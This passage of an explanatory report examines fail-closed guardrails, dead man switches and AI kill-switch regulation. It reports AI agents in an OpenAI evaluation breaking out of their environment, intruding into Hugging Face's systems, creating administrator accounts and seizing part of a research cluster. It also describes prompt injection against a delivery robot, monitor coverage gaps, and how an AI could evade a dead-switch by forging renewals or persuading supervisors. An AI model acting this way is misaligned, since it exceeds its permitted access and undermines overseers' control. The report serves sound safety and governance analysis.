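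Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) chose the opposite setting for a similar purpose in *LEANGUARD*. Their software, LeanGuard, refuses an action if the data its rules need is missing or malformed, because missing data can otherwise lead to approval. For example, if a rule forbids a second refund on an order, a program that treats a missing refund status as "not yet refunded" will approve the payment. LeanGuard treats the missing status as an error and refuses.

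They tested LeanGuard on simulated customer-service tasks from the same benchmark Reddy and colleagues used. Agents carried out at least 33 changes forbidden by LeanGuard's rules when running without it, and none with it. Average task completion across five models fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when LeanGuard only refused. When its refusals also included the broken rule and a hint, completion was 70.9 percent, a drop that was not statistically significant.

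On a second benchmark, which measures attacks, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. The share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, probably in large part because the test's permissions let agents read records but not change them. That share did not fall in the telecoms tasks, which required no changes to records.

Task completion rose with the gates that fail open and fell slightly with LeanGuard. This is not evidence that failing open works better, because the two teams used different models and rules, and neither tested its software both failing open and failing closed.

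### A robot that keeps a few emergency actions

A strict fail-closed rule can be dangerous if it also blocks the action that would make a situation safe, as the closed condenser valves did at Fukushima. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design meant to avoid this in robots that take their plans from a language model.

In the AuthGuard-R paper's example, a hospital worker authorises a robot to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, the robot's camera picks up a notice with an instruction to deliver all packages to Station 103. The new route is physically safe, so it would pass a collision check, but nobody authorised it. AuthGuard-R compares each action that the model proposes with a digitally signed mission, which lists the permitted robot, objects, places, limits and times. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, and the robot acts only if the action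 passes both checks.

AuthGuard-R fails closed for ordinary actions, refusing them if the signature is invalid, the mission has expired, a field is missing, the information about the robot's state is out of date or the checking program raises an error. The stated reason is that an attacker may be influencing the model, so the model's proposals carry no authority of their own. If the authorisation program crashes, the robot's controller must not carry out the model's raw command.

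Chepuri and Srivastava accept that this can leave a robot stranded when the gate, the clock or the network is unavailable. They propose a small set of actions that operators approve in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or asking a person for help. A separate policy lists these actions and limits when the robot may use them. If the main gate has crashed, something outside it has to apply this policy. The design's trusted emergency controller could presumably do so.

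Attackers can also exploit exceptions. In an early test, the mission policy was supposed to let the robot return to base only when a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but the researchers had left out that condition, so the gate accepted an unwarranted return. When they added the condition and replayed the action, the gate refused it. An emergency policy with a missing condition would have the same weakness. If the bank let its assistant freeze a customer's card while the main check was down, it would need another way to confirm the customer's identity, or a stranger could freeze the card.

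The researchers ran 240 attacks on two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models proposed an unauthorised action in 109 of them, 86 of which came from Qwen, and AuthGuard-R refused all 109. It also refused 11 hand-written attacks and accepted all seven legitimate actions in a control test. Seven is too few to show that the gate rarely blocks legitimate actions. Even if it wrongly refused about a third of them, it would accept seven in a row about 5 percent of the time.

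These tests show that the gate makes the right decisions while it is running, but they did not cover the emergency actions or what happens when the gate crashes. The gate is not yet connected to a full robot simulator, and the proofs exclude attacks that overload the gate or cut its power. Anyone who can make a fail-closed check fail or refuse can stop legitimate work.

Stopping is easier when another control system can take over. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) describes a language model that supervises a simulated distillation plant by proposing targets for ordinary controllers. If the connection to the model fails or times out, the supervising program logs the failure and ends its loop without retrying or switching to another model. The ordinary controllers do not depend on the model, so they can presumably keep the plant running. A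 delivery robot whose only source of plans is a language model has no other system to choose its next destination, so it needs a few actions prepared in advance.

### What nobody has measured

Nobody appears to have published figures on how often deployed guardrails are down. Weng and colleagues counted permissive error handlers in code, but a handler runs only when an error occurs, and their method cannot show how often that happens. The tests of the airline, LeanGuard and robot gates all measured decisions made while the software was working.

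The missing figure matters because it determines whether outages or wrong verdicts let through more forbidden text. With steady traffic and the miss rate of Uber's classifier, a fail-open gateway would let more through during outages than during normal operation only if the classifier was down more than about 4.5 percent of the time, or 16 days a year. A well-run service should be down much less often. Attackers who wait for outages would lower this threshold, but no one has published measurements of how often they do this.

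There is also no published comparison of the same gate on the same traffic under both failure settings. Such a test would run the gate normally, make it crash at random on a known share of requests, and count the harmful actions that pass when it fails open and the valid ones it blocks when it fails closed. Reddy and colleagues could have estimated part of this from the errors their system recorded.

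Companies that run gateways could supply much of the missing evidence from their own logs. Gateways such as those from Databricks and AISIX record failed checks separately, so their operators could publish the fraction of checks that failed to complete, along with the length of each outage. That would show how often the failure setting is used, but measuring the harm would still require examining a sample of what passed unchecked.

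## Stopping AI systems when human oversight goes silent

A log of failed checks is useful only if someone acts on it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff received several warnings about its models' behaviour but did not stop the evaluation involved until after the models had broken into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment that OpenAI intended to isolate from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to the evaluation on 20 July.

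OpenAI runs these evaluations without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work, because the classifiers would hide what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the evaluation also lacked the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

Another gap was in monitoring coverage. OpenAI used monitors to check models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write while working, for signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident.

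A heartbeat can reveal that a monitor has stopped only if another part of the system checks for it. Nothing was checking here, because nobody had attached the monitor. An empty list of checks has a similar flaw, since it lets everything through. The software that launches evaluations could close this gap by blocking any run that lacks a working monitor and ending the run if the monitor stops reporting.

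OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitor for its review using what it knew about the incident. A monitor may do less well on behaviour nobody has seen before.

OpenAI's staff received some warnings at the time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI states in its technical report that the on-call staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

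Staff looked at the June alert and decided to continue the evaluation. A dead man switch would not have fired, because they had responded. OpenAI has since acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of trouble. When it opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders responsible did not know how significant the agents' messages to each other were. Responders fixed the faults they had found, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

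The next alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and led responders to stop the evaluation, but they only began doing so at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. About four hours after the alert, the agents had also gained control of part of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Stopping the evaluation within 30 minutes would probably have prevented this, but staff didn't link the alert to the evaluation until later. Responders need to know which evaluation to stop before they can act quickly, and OpenAI says it is building tools that can find and halt evaluations by task or type of agent.

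### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August OpenAI announced a new procedure for serious alerts, and press accounts of it differ. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes tools that alert staff within 30 minutes and trigger "an automatic pause" if nobody resolves the alert in that time, which would make the procedure a dead man switch. An earlier article, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026), says instead that the procedure calls for staff to pause the work.

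OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets two separate 30-minute periods. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they "are expected to pause the activity". The activity could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first flags it, even if everyone follows the procedure.

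The rule makes stopping the default, but a person still has to carry it out. If nobody sees the page, the text describes nothing that would stop the run. If each of the three teams independently missed 5 percent of its pages, all three would miss the same page about once in 8,000 alerts. But if they share a paging service that is down 0.1 percent of the time, nobody receives the page about once in 1,000 alerts, and adding a fourth team on the same service would not help.

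The more important change is that the August rule requires staff to establish that the alert is false before they let the work continue. In June, they considered whether they needed to stop the evaluation. The June alert was real, so the new rule would have called for a pause if OpenAI had put the alert in the most serious category. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done so, because the alert concerned network activity and came from a different monitoring tool.

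On 26 August 2026, OpenAI added that it was working on infrastructure to end evaluations if paged staff do not respond within a short period. This would be a dead man switch, although the announcement mentions only evaluations, not training. OpenAI also said its eventual goal was "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe problems. The automatic stop was still only planned at that point, although some readers thought OpenAI already had one.

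Such a switch would probably cause few unnecessary stops. If the monitor raised one false highest-priority alert a day and staff failed to answer 1 percent of them in time, the switch would end about four harmless evaluations a year, which OpenAI could run again. Ending a long training run would cost more, but the company could resume it from a saved copy of the model.

### Stopping before anyone answers

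Anthropic also had incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier the company built in response. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person. The task stops even if that person is asleep and the investigation starts late.

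OpenAI uses a similar order for a model that can work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look acceptable separately can add up to something the user would not approve. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. If the user never answers, the session presumably stays paused. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

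| Arrangement | When the monitor flags serious activity | If nobody answers the alert |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August rule | Staff have 30 minutes to clear the alert or pause the work | The work continues |
| OpenAI's planned addition for evaluations | Staff receive a page | The system ends the evaluation |
| OpenAI's monitor for long sessions | The monitor pauses the session | The session presumably stays paused |
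| Anthropic's classifier for evaluations | The classifier blocks the action and ends the task | The task has already ended |

All four arrangements begin when a monitor detects something, but neither company specifies what happens if the monitor crashes. Anthropic's classifier is a software-operated kill switch, and it could fail open unless the task also depends on a heartbeat from the classifier.

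### Switches that act unless someone renews them

Contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, have argued for "dead-switches" on advanced AI systems. These systems would keep running only while their human supervisors regularly confirmed that they should, so the switch would act as a lease on the whole system.

A kill switch works only if someone notices the danger, persuades whoever has authority to act, and gets the command to the system. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, independently, the kill switch works only about 73 percent of the time. A dead-switch stops the system when a supervisor falls ill, a network fails, or a committee cannot agree, whereas under a kill switch the committee's deadlock would leave the system running.

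A dead-switch also changes what an AI system could gain by interfering with its supervisors. Without one, a system might avoid shutdown by blocking messages or disabling a monitor. A dead-switch would stop the system in response to that interference, so to keep running it would have to forge a renewal or persuade someone to grant one. Keeping the signing key on a separate machine makes forgery harder but does not protect against persuasion.

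Another proposal puts the expiry date in the hardware. An AI chip would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, digitally signed by a regulator or manufacturer. The chip would check the signature itself and slow down or stop when the licence ran out. A licence could last for a fixed time or for a fixed amount of computation. A computation limit does not depend on a clock that someone might set back, but an idle chip could keep its licence indefinitely.

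The length of the licence determines how much computing chips can still do after supervision ends. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips with 30-day licences, renewed only when they expire, and the expiry dates are evenly spread. If the issuer stops renewing the licences, the chips can still do about 150,000 chip-days of work. One-day licences would reduce this to about 5,000, but a day-long outage at the issuer would then stop every chip. For an AI system that might cause harm within hours, a monthly licence is far too slow to be the main protection. It is better suited to preventing someone from running stolen or smuggled chips for years.

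### Objections to renewal

A switch on one installation doesn't stop someone who has a copy of the model from running it elsewhere without the switch. Chip licences partly solve this problem, because a copied model still needs chips, but they can't stop a copy on older chips without the mechanism or on chips from a manufacturer that does not take part. Programs that an agent has already started may also keep running after the agent stops. During their first hours of work on 20 July, OpenAI's responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the company's models had created. A dead man switch therefore also needs to revoke the passwords and permissions that the system used, so that anything it left behind loses access.

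People may also renew without looking, as railway drivers can answer a vigilance device without noticing the signals. Anthropic found a related problem in its training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, which left those tasks in use for longer. One remedy is to test supervisors by planting violations in randomly chosen renewals. If one renewal in 50 contained a planted violation, a supervisor who renewed every hour without reading would approve one after about two days on average. This would show that the supervisor was not reading, but the tests would also add work for supervisors who were.

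Whoever controls renewal gains power over everyone who depends on the system, because they could threaten to let it stop. Someone else could also use threats to make them keep it running. Dividing control of renewal among several people reduces both risks. Suppose five people hold keys, and each is independently unavailable 5 percent of the time.

| Keys needed to renew | People an attacker must control to keep the system running | People an attacker must control to stop it | Renewals that fail because people are unavailable |
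|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 1 | 5 | Almost none |
| Any three of five | 3 | 3 | About 0.1 percent |
| All five | 5 | 1 | About 23 percent |

Requiring three of the five keys protects equally against both kinds of coercion, and few renewals fail by accident. The protection is weaker if all five keyholders have the same employer, who could pressure them together. Chip licences raise the same problem between countries, since a government that issues them could cut off a rival's data centres. Several countries could share the keys, but they would first have to agree on who holds them.

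The objection about false confidence is harder to answer. A company with a dead man switch may relax its other protections, even though the switch does nothing while supervisors mistakenly keep renewing the system's authorization. Monitors can mislead those supervisors. In later tests, Anthropic found that new monitors that review activity after the fact would have missed one of the company's own incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated. Regularly withholding a renewal on purpose would show that the switch can stop the system, but not that supervisors know when to use it.

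Some systems are also dangerous to stop. If an AI model were controlling part of a power grid, its operators would need a simpler controller that could take over when the renewal failed. Otherwise they would have a strong reason to renew no matter what the model was doing, and the switch would provide no protection.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users and shut it down. The draft dated 13 July would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

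The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. The order would have to be proportionate, so the department could restrict a system instead of shutting it down. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company, not the government, would carry out the order. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

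The draft bill addresses official silence only in its appeals process. A company could appeal to the department within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the appeal, and the appeal would fail if the department did not decide within five days. The department's silence would therefore keep a stopped system off, but the bill would not stop a running system if the department never noticed an incident.

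The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face intrusion began in a structured test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered it. A regulator could argue that an attack on another company's real systems was no longer part of the test, but the draft does not settle the question.

The draft would also require the department to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. These could recommend a dead man switch, but the draft doesn't require them to. When writing its rules, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require graduated measures, such as moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

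Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. On 26 November it was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the newly elected members took office in January. If the bill does not pass by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

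### Articles 14 and 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is already law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. High-risk systems include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, so the rules would cover some of a bank's software but probably not its customer-service assistant. Article 14 requires designers to make human oversight possible. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it on command, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

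Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Each decision is therefore fail-closed if the reviewers are absent, even though the system can keep running.

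Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows robustness to come from technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A company could use a dead man switch to help meet the resilience requirement, but the article does not require one and would also allow a backup that keeps the system running.

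An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Even then, a company could comply with Article 14 by giving its staff a working stop button, even if the system would keep running when no one is there to press it.
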